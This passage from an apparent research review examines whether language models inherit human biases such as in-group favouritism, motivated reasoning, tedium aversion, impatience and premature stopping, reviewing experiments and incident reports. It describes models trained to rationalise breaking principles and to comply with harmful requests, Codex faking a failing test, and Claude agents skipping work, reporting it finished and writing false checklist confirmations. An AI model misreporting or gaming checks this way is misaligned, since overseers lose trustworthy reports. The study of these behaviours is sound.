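With the smallest model, left-wing personas were more willing to call a post hateful, whoever it attacked. This is a difference in threshold and does not require favouritism. With the two larger models, each side was more likely to recognise hate against its own side, and this pattern held for all seven groups. A difference in threshold cannot explain this, because it would make the same side more likely to flag both kinds of post.

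Personas barely changed the text models' accuracy on ordinary hate speech. Qwen2.5 32B scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one. The bias was therefore easy to miss in overall results, and it does not look like a general loss of ability.

It is less clear whether the personas were reasoning towards a conclusion they wanted. Civelli and colleagues measured the personas' verdicts, and people with different values can sincerely disagree about what counts as hateful. The pattern may also be stronger in the larger models only because they are better at playing partisans. To show motivated reasoning, a study would need to find that personas apply a rule strictly or loosely depending on whom it helps, for example treating the same phrase as a joke when it attacks the other side and as a threat when it attacks their own.

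In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) tested whether political loyalty affects judgements unrelated to politics. Agents with political personas learned about four sources that answered questions about a meaningless pattern in sentences. The sources differed in how often they agreed with the agent on politics and how often they were right about the pattern. The agents then chose whose answer to see. Given a choice between a like-minded source that was right 50% of the time and an opposing one that was right 80% of the time, GPT-3.5 chose the like-minded one in 72% of cases, Qwen 2.5 72B in 83% and Llama 3 70B in 89%.

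The human experiment that Borah and colleagues adapted found a similar preference, and its participants wrongly believed that like-minded people were better at the task. The model experiment measured the agents' choice of source and their confidence, but not their estimates of each source's accuracy. The agents may have overlooked the accuracy figures and retained only the sources' politics, which would be a failure to learn. A reminder to think about accuracy reduced the preference by 18 percentage points for Qwen, 5 for GPT-3.5 and less than 1 for Llama.

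Models given a persona also defer to similar agents when politics isn't involved. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a one-sentence persona and showed it two other agents' answers to exam questions. One of these agents was similar to it and the other was different. When both answers were wrong, GPT-4o was more likely to adopt the similar agent's answer. On one set of exam questions, the gap in adoption rates was 4.3 percentage points when the two agents were almost equally similar to GPT-4o's persona and 20.8 points when their similarity to it differed most.

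The effect was smaller when only one of the two agents answered. GPT-4o then adopted a wrong answer 38.3% of the time when it came from a similar agent and 30.8% of the time when it came from a dissimilar one. Similarity therefore seems to matter more when the model chooses between two agents than when it decides whether to believe one.

Some of this may be a sensible judgement of expertise. In one of the study's example prompts, the agent is a software engineer, the similar adviser is a data scientist who values analytical thinking, and the different one is an artist who values intuition. The data scientist is more likely to be right on a technical question. Using many personas should reduce the problem, since an artist's similar adviser would be another artist, but a better test would give both advisers the same qualifications. The prompts also told the agents not to write out their reasoning,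 so the experiment shows whose answers they accepted but not how they justified it.

It is also unclear what conclusion the agents would have wanted in these two experiments. A Republican persona has no reason to want a nonsense sentence to contain a pattern, and a software engineer gains nothing if London is the capital of France. The agents may have wanted to side with someone like themselves, but trusting the wrong source is enough to explain what they did.

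All three studies told the model whom to play, so they mainly support the weakest claim in the first section, that a model can portray someone with the quirk. The models probably learned the pattern from human text, because the prompts named an identity without explaining how to favour it. But a model that judges posts as a partisan would is roughly following its instructions, and the ordinary Assistant may not behave the same way. In the study by Lei and colleagues, an instruction to ignore similarity reduced the favouritism more than two elaborate reasoning procedures did, as we would expect if the bias was largely part of the role.

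A model may take a conservative position because it is playing a conservative or because it is flattering a conservative user, so experiments need a separate control for flattery. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies the user's political identity, the user's stated opinion and the model's own persona separately, so it can test whether a persona still favours its own side when the user belongs to the other one.

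### Training an aim and then forbidding it

Howe and Carroll instead used reward to train Llama 3 8B to favor a certain kind of answer, then told it to follow principles that required the opposite. They tested whether the model would drop the trained preference, openly break the principles, or argue that its preferred answer satisfied them.

There were five settings:

| Answers rewarded in training | What the principles asked for |
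|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| Choosing a safe, middling outcome | Taking a risk for a better outcome |
| Taking the risk | Choosing the safe outcome |
| Waiting for a larger reward | Taking a smaller reward now |
| Taking the smaller reward now | Waiting for the larger one |

Howe and Carroll took the harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and removed 100 that involved copyright, leaving 300. For the other settings, they used 288 questions about risk and 299 about waiting. They held back about a fifth of the questions in each setting for testing.

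Training took ten rounds. In each, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, each with reasoning followed by an answer. Another copy of Llama scored the responses to harmful requests from 1 (complete refusal) to 10 (full compliance). In the other settings, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. Howe and Carroll then trained the model towards its highest-scoring response and away from its lowest-scoring one. The opposing principles appeared only in the tests.

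As training went on, all the models followed the principles less, and their reasoning became more strained. The model trained on harmful requests at first refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after four rounds it gave instructions. In another case, a model concluded that writing a racist essay would benefit society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help fight racism.

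To measure this, Howe and Carroll had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave it the principles, the user's question, the reasoning and a list of warning signs, such as vague statements and leaps in logic. The average rating rose during training.

One of the researchers checked the judge by rating 50 responses from the eighth round of one setting, in which the model had learned to take immediate rewards despite principles that required it to wait. The researcher's and judge's ratings were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46. Three of the other four pairs differed by two points, and the last consisted of a 1 and a 5. When the researchers grouped the ratings into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80. This is good agreement, but it comes from only one of the five settings and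 one human rater, who was involved in the study.

The judge also made mistakes. It rated one response's reasoning as fully genuine even though the model, told to consider long-term benefit, chose an immediate prize because it might not need the later one in a year. Such excuses also led a small automated reviewer to approve some answers that it had rejected when it saw them without the reasoning.

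The two risk settings are the best evidence that the bad reasoning was not just due to an eight-billion-parameter model being too weak to apply a list of principles. A model too weak to reason about risk might wrongly favour caution, but we would expect it to do so whatever its training. In these settings, the answer the reasoning supported depended on the reward. The model trained to be safe defended caution even when its principles favoured boldness, and the model trained to take risks did the reverse. Strained reasoning increased in both cases.

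The prompt may have exaggerated the effect. In the four settings about risk and waiting, Howe and Carroll had the model say which answer it believed was right before working through the principles, so it had a position to defend from the start. They therefore also tried simply telling the models to follow the principles rigorously. The models then followed the principles more often on average, but in most settings compliance still fell during training, though less smoothly. Committing to an answer first may explain some of the excuses, but it can't explain why disobedience generally increased with training. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

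### Where the aim and the excuses came from

The models' preferences in these experiments came from reward. Howe and Carroll rewarded opposite answers in copies of one model, and the copies learned opposite preferences. This is close to the direct test of the reward explanation described in the first section. Every copy had the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain why one defended caution and another defended risk.

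The excuses are harder to trace. Apart from small penalties for bad formatting, the researchers rewarded answers, not particular kinds of reasoning. A model also couldn't have practised explaining away the principles, because it had not seen them in training. It must already have been able to make a rule seem to permit what it forbids, or have combined other abilities to do so. Human text is full of people doing this, so the ability could plausibly have come from there. But Llama 3 8B had already been through its developer's post-training, which may have taught it to justify whatever answer it gives.

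The training in Howe and Carroll's experiment could also have contributed. High-scoring responses included the model's reasoning, so training on them also made similar reasoning more likely. After ten rounds, the model had practised giving arguments for one option. When it then had to discuss principles that favoured the other option, the easiest continuation may have been to attach the familiar arguments to the new principles. The result would read like an excuse even if the model had not picked up the human habit of making excuses.

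The simplest explanation of these results is therefore that reward gave the model its aim, while its style of justification may come from human text. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model inherited a human motive. The results do not show that a model would slant its reasoning towards an aim it had not been trained to pursue, or that it learned self-deception from human text as well as the language people use when they deceive themselves.

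A better way to find the source of the excuses would be to adapt the pretraining experiment proposed in the second section, leaving accounts of people rationalising their choices out of the training data. If the model still made excuses under the same rewards, the excuses would need another explanation.

Researchers could also test whether the excuses affect the answer by replacing a model's slanted reasoning with a fair analysis of the principles just before it answers. If the model still chose the rewarded option, the excuse would not have affected the choice, and the written reasoning would probably be unfaithful as well as motivated. If it switched, the slanted reasoning would have helped produce the original choice. Another test would be to gradually weaken the case for the rewarded option. A model that depended on a plausible excuse should give up the option at some point, while one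 that had only learned to choose it might keep doing so after its arguments had become absurd.

None of these experiments tested whether an ordinary assistant slants evidence towards something it already prefers. Gilg and colleagues' work on preferences between tasks suggests a way to test this. Researchers could find two tasks that a model likes about equally, steer it towards one, and ask it to rate the same evidence about which is more useful. If its ratings shifted with its preference, that would link preference to judgment much more directly than a party label does. A similar test could show whether an agent that prefers to stop is quicker to accept evidence that its work is done.

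## Dislike of tedious work and preference for sooner rewards

Procrastination, in the strict sense, is putting off something one intends to do while believing that the delay will make things worse. A student is procrastinating if she plans to start an essay on Monday, knows that a late start will make it worse, and cleans the kitchen instead. If she moves the essay to Thursday because the library is closed on Monday, she is just rescheduling. Accounts of procrastination usually attribute it to dislike of the task and to giving the present too much weight, so that an hour of boredom today counts for more than a long, anxious evening later in the week.

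A language model could dislike tedious work without preferring sooner rewards, or the reverse, and researchers have mostly studied the two separately. They test for the dislike by letting models choose between tasks, and for the preference by offering models sums of money at different dates.

### Choosing the shorter list

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a choice between two versions of the same job, one with twice as many items as the other. The models came from ten providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three jobs were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA.

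For most jobs, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Metaphors take more text, so those choices ranged from 1 versus 2 to 16 versus 32. Each model made 900 choices, naming the version it wanted on the first line of its answer and then doing the work. Economists call this a revealed preference, rather than a stated one, because the chooser has to act on the choice.

A model might prefer short outputs of every kind, so the researchers looked at the difference between tedious and creative jobs. Let *T* be the average amount of text, including any written reasoning, that a model needs to finish the shorter version. For each model and job, they fitted the curve

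P(chooses shorter) = σ(*a* + *b* log₂ *T*)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They averaged each curve over the model's usual range of output lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. If a model chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious jobs and 50% of the time for creative ones, its tedium gap would be 0.30.

Models usually chose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, and this gap was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap correlated at 0.83 with scores on a general intelligence index. Among the nine that answered without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance in so small a group. Excluding Google's Gemini models lowered the overall correlation to 0.49.

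The stronger models were not lazier in general. Higher-scoring reasoning models also chose longer creative tasks more often. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time with a command line and web access, the more capable ones made more tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures such as Mandelbrot sets, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

A model that chose 80 temperatures over 160 may have been avoiding mistakes rather than tedium, because the three tedious jobs are also the three with right answers. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect list is about 45% for 80 items and 20% for 160, so a model that aims for a perfect list should take the shorter one. One weak crossword clue does not spoil a whole set in the same way. The prompt also told models not to show their working, which makes mistakes more likely, and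 sorting 160 words is harder per word than sorting 80. Nor was the choice procrastination, since the prompt allowed either length and the model started work at once.

The calculation explanation doesn't easily explain why better models had a larger tedium gap, since they make fewer mistakes and should have less reason to avoid long lists. But they may also be better at anticipating their mistakes. Researchers could separate tedium from risk of error by offering tasks with only one of them. For example, copying the same sentence 80 times is dull but almost impossible to get wrong, while a short logic puzzle can be answered incorrectly but isn't repetitive.

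Models' avoidance of long, dull lists may have a narrower cause than a general dislike of repetition. If they disliked repetition as people do, they should also look for variety in other settings, but *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* found that none of the tested models matched the full range of human exploration when choosing their own goals.

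### Questions modelled on the models' own essays

Wang and colleagues also tested what models would rather do than dull work. They asked each model to write 20 essays about anything it liked. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The researchers then gave a model essays like these and had it write casual questions that might have prompted them. For instance, it wrote a question about what makes fungi so special for an essay on their hidden complexity.

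They called these 20 invented questions "leisure" and mixed them with 180 real ones from the website Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and product recommendations. Each model was given 900 pairs of questions and answered the one it preferred from each pair. Nearly every model ranked leisure first, often by hundreds of points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models.

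The word "leisure" overstates what these choices show. Models readily produce the text requested by questions built from their own writing, so they may choose those questions as much for ease as for enjoyment. Such questions also rarely require facts about the user or a judgement that might offend. In a wider set of 514 questions, models strongly avoided those whose truthful answers would be unwelcome, by 310 points compared with questions that carried little such risk. Models may have inherited this pattern from people, who put off awkward emails for a similar reason, or it may come from developers training assistants to please users.

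### Whether training explains these tastes

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Companies want to sell models that automate dull work, so they have no reason to train models to dislike it, and a helpful assistant should not dislike it. A preference for shorter outputs cannot alone explain the dislike, because that preference was weaker on creative tasks. The preference for contemplative questions is also odd in models trained intensively in coding.

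By this argument, developers probably did not intend these tastes, but training often has unintended effects. If an automatic check rewards only fully correct answers, long lists earn less reward on average than short ones, and a model could learn to avoid them. This is speculative, since it assumes that failing on long lists in training would lead a model to choose shorter ones when given the choice. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model on the same exercises, giving some copies credit for each correct item and others only for a perfect list.

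The argument also concerns only post-training, and models could learn an aversion to tedium in pretraining. Human writing describes sorting and copying as chores, and the persona selection model predicts that an assistant will keep some human traits that nobody rewarded. A helpful human assistant can find filing tedious and still do it. If post-training cannot explain tedium aversion, inheritance becomes more plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not test base models or human participants for comparison.

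In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate their motivation for 1,305 tasks from 0 to 100. Repetitive tasks scored low, and the models explained low scores with words such as "tedious" and "chore". For 60 of the tasks, the researchers also asked 162 people how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of a person and at 0.39 with what they expected of an AI system.

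Participants expected a person, but not an AI system, to be keen on volunteering at an animal shelter, and the models rated it highly. They appear to have learned this judgement from human text, since a language model cannot do such work. But the ratings are self-reports, and may reflect what people enjoy rather than a preference that affects the model's own choices.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* comes closest to a base-model test. It studied the same Gemma model that Gilg and colleagues later steered, measured how strongly the post-trained version favoured each of thousands of tasks, and then predicted those preferences from internal activity. When tested on topics left out of the fitting, predictions from the post-trained model's activity had a correlation of 0.82 with the preferences, compared with 0.63 for predictions from the base model's activity. Predictions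 from a separate program that encoded only the meaning of the task's text had a correlation of 0.35.

Much of what predicts the assistant's tastes is therefore present before post-training. But the base model may represent facts about a task, such as its difficulty or risk, without having the tastes itself, and post-training may later turn those facts into reasons to choose or avoid the task. The gap between the base and post-trained models was largest for harmful requests, mathematics and coding, which developers concentrate on in post-training. The study did not measure tedium.

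Training on text can change a model's task preferences even when no choices are rewarded. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, forum threads and other documents about how people use AI. One set described users who mostly exploit others. They then used a version of the choice test from Wang and colleagues, with 30 tedious and 30 creative tasks, and varied who would benefit from the work. The original model preferred helping the user to helping a third party by 1.57 on a scale where zero is indifference. After training on the documents about exploitative users, that preference fell to 0.15.

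This result concerns which users a model prefers to help, and the analysis adjusted for how tedious the tasks were. Still, training on documents that described users' motives was enough to change which tasks the model preferred, even though the documents did not train it to choose between tasks. The same method could directly test whether models inherit a dislike of tedious work from their training data, by using matched documents that portray clerical work as either miserable or satisfying.

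### Effort on disliked tasks

People often do a job badly when they dislike it. If models do the same, a dislike of tedious work would matter even when they can't choose their tasks, because users would get worse work on the jobs they most want to hand over.

Nahum and colleagues found that models did better work on tasks they had rated as more motivating, but the correlation with judged performance was only 0.33. The ratings also partly reflected ability, since models' ratings of their sense of mastery and lack of fear closely tracked their overall motivation scores. Some of the tasks were impossible or unethical, and one was to count to a billion. A model that rates such a task low and then does it poorly may only have predicted its own performance accurately.

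Some prompts did reduce effort. The model gave shorter and worse responses when it was told that its effort would make no real difference and that there was no point in trying hard, but this is close to an instruction to do less. An offer of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task but did not reliably improve how well they did it.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) uses a stricter design that keeps the task fixed. Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, to work out what each model preferred. They then asked the models for essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. A panel of other models compared the pieces without seeing what was at stake.

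| What varied in the prompt | How often the panel preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A liked outcome, against a disliked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a great effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better or worse work on these tasks, and an instruction to try harder made a large difference. The prospect of an outcome they had said they preferred made no detectable difference, except in the last row, where the models did worse work for causes that developers train them to refuse, such as weapons development.

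Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, which tested five leading models with 72 potential donation recipients. The models advised users to donate to the recipients the models preferred, and they refused requests for donation advice more often when those requests involved recipients they liked less. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks with tools, preferences made no detectable difference.

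Both experiments varied who or what would benefit from the work, but not how pleasant the work was. People can care little about a charity and still enjoy writing its appeal. The missing experiment would change only how much a model dislikes a task, perhaps by steering, and then count its errors. Gilg and colleagues found that steering Gemma to dislike one of two harmless tasks could make it avoid that task completely, while steering it to like the task made it only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because it already rated most ordinary tasks highly. If Gemma also made more mistakes converting temperatures when steered to dislike the task, dislike would be affecting its effort as well as its choices.

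### When ten now beats fourteen tomorrow

The other ingredient of procrastination has a standard formula. Economists say that people discount future rewards, meaning that they value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. In the hyperbolic version, which *LLM economicus?* (2024) applied to language models, a reward of size *x* after a delay *d* is worth

U(*x*, *d*) = *x* / (1 + *kd*)

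A larger *k* means more impatience. Suppose *k* is 0.5 per day, and someone can have 10 units of something now or 14 a day later:

| When the choice falls | Value of the earlier 10 | Value of the later 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10.00 | 9.33 |
| In ten days or eleven | 1.67 | 2.15 |

Ten days ahead, this person prefers to wait for the later reward of 14, but when the day comes, they take the sooner reward of 10. This is a preference reversal because they have learned nothing new in between. Under exponential discounting, each extra day reduces value by the same proportion, so the choice never reverses just because time has passed.

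The same numbers lead to procrastination if they measure unpleasantness. Suppose writing an essay involves 10 units of unpleasantness if the student does it one day and 14 if the student rushes it the next. Ten days before the earlier date, that date seems less unpleasant, at 1.67 against 2.15, so the student plans to write the essay then. When the day comes, writing immediately feels like 10 and rushing tomorrow feels like only 9.33, so the student waits. People who know this about themselves have a reason to restrict their future choices, for example by asking a supervisor for an early deadline. Malberg and colleagues cite the economist David Laibson for this consequence of hyperbolic discounting.

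### Conflicting results on discounting

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5 chose the sooner reward regardless of size and compared amounts only when the dates were the same. No discount rate *k* describes this, because no later sum would be large enough to make up for the wait. A year later, *LLM economicus?* found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people, for sums up to $1,000 and delays from a month to 50 years. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

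*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount between $500 and $30,000 after a number of months, then estimated the later amount that each model valued the same as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. The paper concludes that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but a good hyperbolic fit doesn't show how steeply a model discounts, because patient and impatient people can both discount hyperbolically with different discount rates (*k*).

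*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this one. It offered models sums of roughly $25 to $85 and varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting. Anyone who discounts the future should wait more often as the extra money grows and less often as the delay lengthens. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern, so a discount rate fitted to their choices means little.

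Model size may explain some of the conflict. The models that gave disorderly answers included the small Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, and *Utility Engineering* found the human-like curve mainly in larger models. But the questions also differed in their amounts and wording, and how much each factor matters will be unclear until the same models answer both sets.

Even a perfect hyperbolic fit would not show that a model reverses its preferences. *Utility Engineering* always compared a later sum with money now, so it did not test choices between two distant dates. The test by Malberg and colleagues compares both cases, and counts the bias only if a model takes the smaller sum when it is immediate and the larger one when both are distant. In the swap experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, the average preference for sooner rewards was too small to distinguish from zero.

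### What imaginary money can reveal

A model choosing between $1,000 now and a larger sum later neither receives money nor waits for it, so its answer could be advice to a user, a calculation based on interest rates or a prediction of what a person would say. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking sum in one week. It switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. Asked why, it referred to what "humans tend to" value and named hyperbolic discounting. A model's explanation may not give the true cause of its choice, but this one shows that the model knew the textbook result, so contamination from its training data is a serious possibility.

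A model's choices about money are poor predictors of its choices even in other games about money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated what models cared about from their answers to direct questions, then used those estimates to predict how the models would play the last round of several games. The models had no later rounds to plan for, so impatience cannot explain the wrong predictions. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

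Training can also easily shift a model's preference toward sooner or later rewards, as Howe and Carroll's experiment showed. A discount curve measured in a finished assistant could therefore come from human text, post-training or both.

Researchers have begun to look for time preferences inside models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses forced choices between rewards at different delays, partly because each answer is a single piece of text whose internal causes are easier to trace. The paper notes that this method separates preference from effort, attention and planning. This helps in studying time preference, but it leaves out much of what makes people put off essays, because procrastination depends on effort and planning.

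Delaying gratification also requires repeated choices. A child who has agreed to wait for two sweets has to keep refusing the one on the table. The equivalent for an agent would be a long task that it could end at any step for a small reward or continue for a larger one. Quitting early would not be enough to show impatience, because agents stop early for many other reasons.

To procrastinate, an agent would need to form an intention and then fail to act on it. Suppose an agent has to relabel 200 files and do some more interesting work, and the relabelling takes more steps the longer it waits. Researchers could ask the agent for a schedule at the start, keep it in context so that the agent cannot forget it, and see whether the agent postpones the files when their turn comes. If it postponed them but not an equally long, interesting job, its own behaviour would show both a dislike of tedious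 work and a preference for sooner rewards. If the agent accepted an offer to lock in its schedule, it would be doing what Laibson's theory predicts for people who expect to give in to the temptation to postpone.

Models can easily be prompted to act as if they dislike tedious work. A model told to play a student with an essay due will put it off and make excuses, because human writing contains plenty of both. Playing a role can also change a model's internal preferences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tested Gemma with some prompts saying that it loved cheese but found mathematics "tedious and draining", and others saying the reverse. Gemma's choices changed, and the internal measure of its preferences changed with them (correlation 0.88). A model's internal dislike of a task can therefore come entirely from one sentence in the prompt.

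## Stopping early and claiming the work is done

Users call an agent lazy when it stops before finishing a task it could have finished, especially if it then reports that the task is done. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a typical case, as told by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files and asked it to check each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude Code returned a full report on all 80 after opening only 11. The story is second-hand and the user is unnamed, but similar complaints about ChatGPT go back to 2023.

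A person who skipped 69 files would probably be avoiding work they found unpleasant. The agent may have done the same, but it may also have lost track of which files it had opened, or have learned in training that a confident report earns as much reward as the work. If it is avoiding effort, it should do as little as possible on any task. If it has lost track, a reliable record of its progress should lead it to skip fewer files. If it has learned to make a good impression, it should work hard on the parts someone is likely to check.

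Some false reports take more effort than they save, so simple effort avoidance explains them poorly. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex agent in mid-2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex reported that it had confirmed its latest answer with a test, and it made a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure.

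### Skipped parts and invented excuses

In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described the problem at length in a Redwood Research post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The post draws mostly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on hard, loosely specified tasks that the agents worked on for long periods without supervision.

Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of large tasks undone and said it had finished. In one case, the model had to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt the program while it ran. It added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The parts it skipped were generally harder, more likely to go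 wrong and difficult to check automatically.

When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. So it may have had this information when it wrote its report. But the question could also have prompted the model to compare its work with the instructions for the first time, or encouraged it to confess. Greenblatt noticed that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume that there was one. A useful control would be to ask the same question after finished tasks and count the false confessions.

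When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model would call it future work or blame nonexistent time constraints. It responded much more readily when a human user hinted that something was missing. If it had a budget, it used that as a reason to stop. Greenblatt eventually blocked it from exiting until it wrote that it had gone through an entire checklist, and it sometimes wrote this when it was false.

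Early stopping was also related to the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can work with. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its window of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Opus 4.6 had a window of 1 million tokens and tended to stop early from around 500,000 to 700,000. The larger window delayed the problem, so the limit seems to matter, but Opus 4.6 still had at least 300,000 tokens left.

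Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He thinks this comes from a mix of habits that earned reward in training rather than from a single plan, and he doesn't consider it intentional sabotage. He also describes agents that behaved as if they were desperate to exit, although their writing did not sound desperate.

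This is one experienced user's account of unusually demanding work. Greenblatt expects much less of this behaviour in ordinary programming under close supervision, and he says some failures may come from a lack of ability.

### An audit of nearly 7,000 sessions

Also in April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April and concluded that the tool had become lazy. The figures are in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), a report that Claude wrote from the session logs and the GitHub user benvanik posted.

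According to the report, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A script that stopped Claude from quitting when it used certain phrases activated 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and never before that date.

That zero is weak evidence of a sudden change, because the phrases went into the script only after incidents in which Claude had used them. By the report's count, only 18 of the recorded phrases were about premature stopping, while 73 were ways of disowning a problem, such as calling it an "existing issue", and 40 were requests for permission to continue. The report's categories add up to 149, not 173.

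Anthropic blamed the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the interface appear frozen.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
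- On 16 April, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final response.

The dates limit how much of the audit these changes can explain. The word limits came two weeks after the data ended, although Nolan lists the attempt at conciseness among the causes. The bug appeared the day after the last recorded use of a blocked phrase. Only the lower reasoning effort came early enough, and it could have contributed to the behaviour in March but not to the earlier decline. Claude's reads per edit had already dropped from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the week after. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so a new model may be part of the reason. The user also went from running at most three sessions at a time in February to sometimes running ten or more in early March.

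According to the data report, the drop in quality coincided with a change, rolled out in stages between 5 and 12 March, that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that this change affected only the display. But another of his comments, posted on Hacker News as bcherny, supports the broader idea that too little reasoning was causing mistakes. Cherny read five transcripts from a user whose sessions were set to high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. A feature that let the model decide how much to think on each turn had apparently given too little reasoning to the turns with invented details. A change in settings can therefore lead to careless work that looks like laziness, even if the model's preferences haven't changed.

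### Working towards a stated count

Controlled tests can separate wanting to stop from losing track. In Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Push Your Agent*, agents had to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 distinct items in a software repository, with between 30 and 180 steps depending on the target. The items were fairly easy to find, and a checker decided whether each one counted. A run succeeded only if

number of distinct valid items ≥ target

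The researchers ran the same agent under three sets of rules. Under the first, it could stop at any time. Under the second, software blocked it from stopping before it reached the target. Under the third, the software also tracked its progress, discarding items the agent had already submitted and moving repeated searches on to new results. The last column of the table shows a different agent, which had a memory system and could stop at any time.

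| Model | Free to stop | Stopping blocked | Stopping blocked and progress tracked | Memory system, free to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

Preventing agents from exiting barely helped the two older models, which suggests that early stopping wasn't the main reason they failed. When GPT-4.1 mini couldn't exit, it kept working, but 87% of the items it submitted were duplicates. Early stopping seems to have mattered more for GPT-5.4, which gained 17 percentage points, although it gained only about 6 in a second agent design.

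Tracking made a large difference, partly because the software filtered out duplicates, changed searches and prevented early exits as well as showing agents their progress. The memory results are more informative because GPT-5.4 could quit at any time. It still succeeded in 72.2% of runs with a memory system, which suggests that its main difficulty was remembering what it had done. However, the memory system also ran the agent in its own way, so memory may not be the only reason for the improvement.

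Better memory isn't always enough. With the memory system, only 13% of GPT-4.1 mini's submissions were duplicates, but it found an average of 2.4 valid items per run. Its reported rate was about 0.18 valid items per step, so it probably stopped long before using all its steps.

Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Both completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine 100-item tasks. Adding a checklist to the prompt did not help.

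A cleaner test of avoidance would show the agent an accurate count, such as "43 of 100 accepted", without filtering its work or preventing it from stopping. If it still quit at 43, poor bookkeeping would no longer be a good explanation.

### Acting when they should hold back

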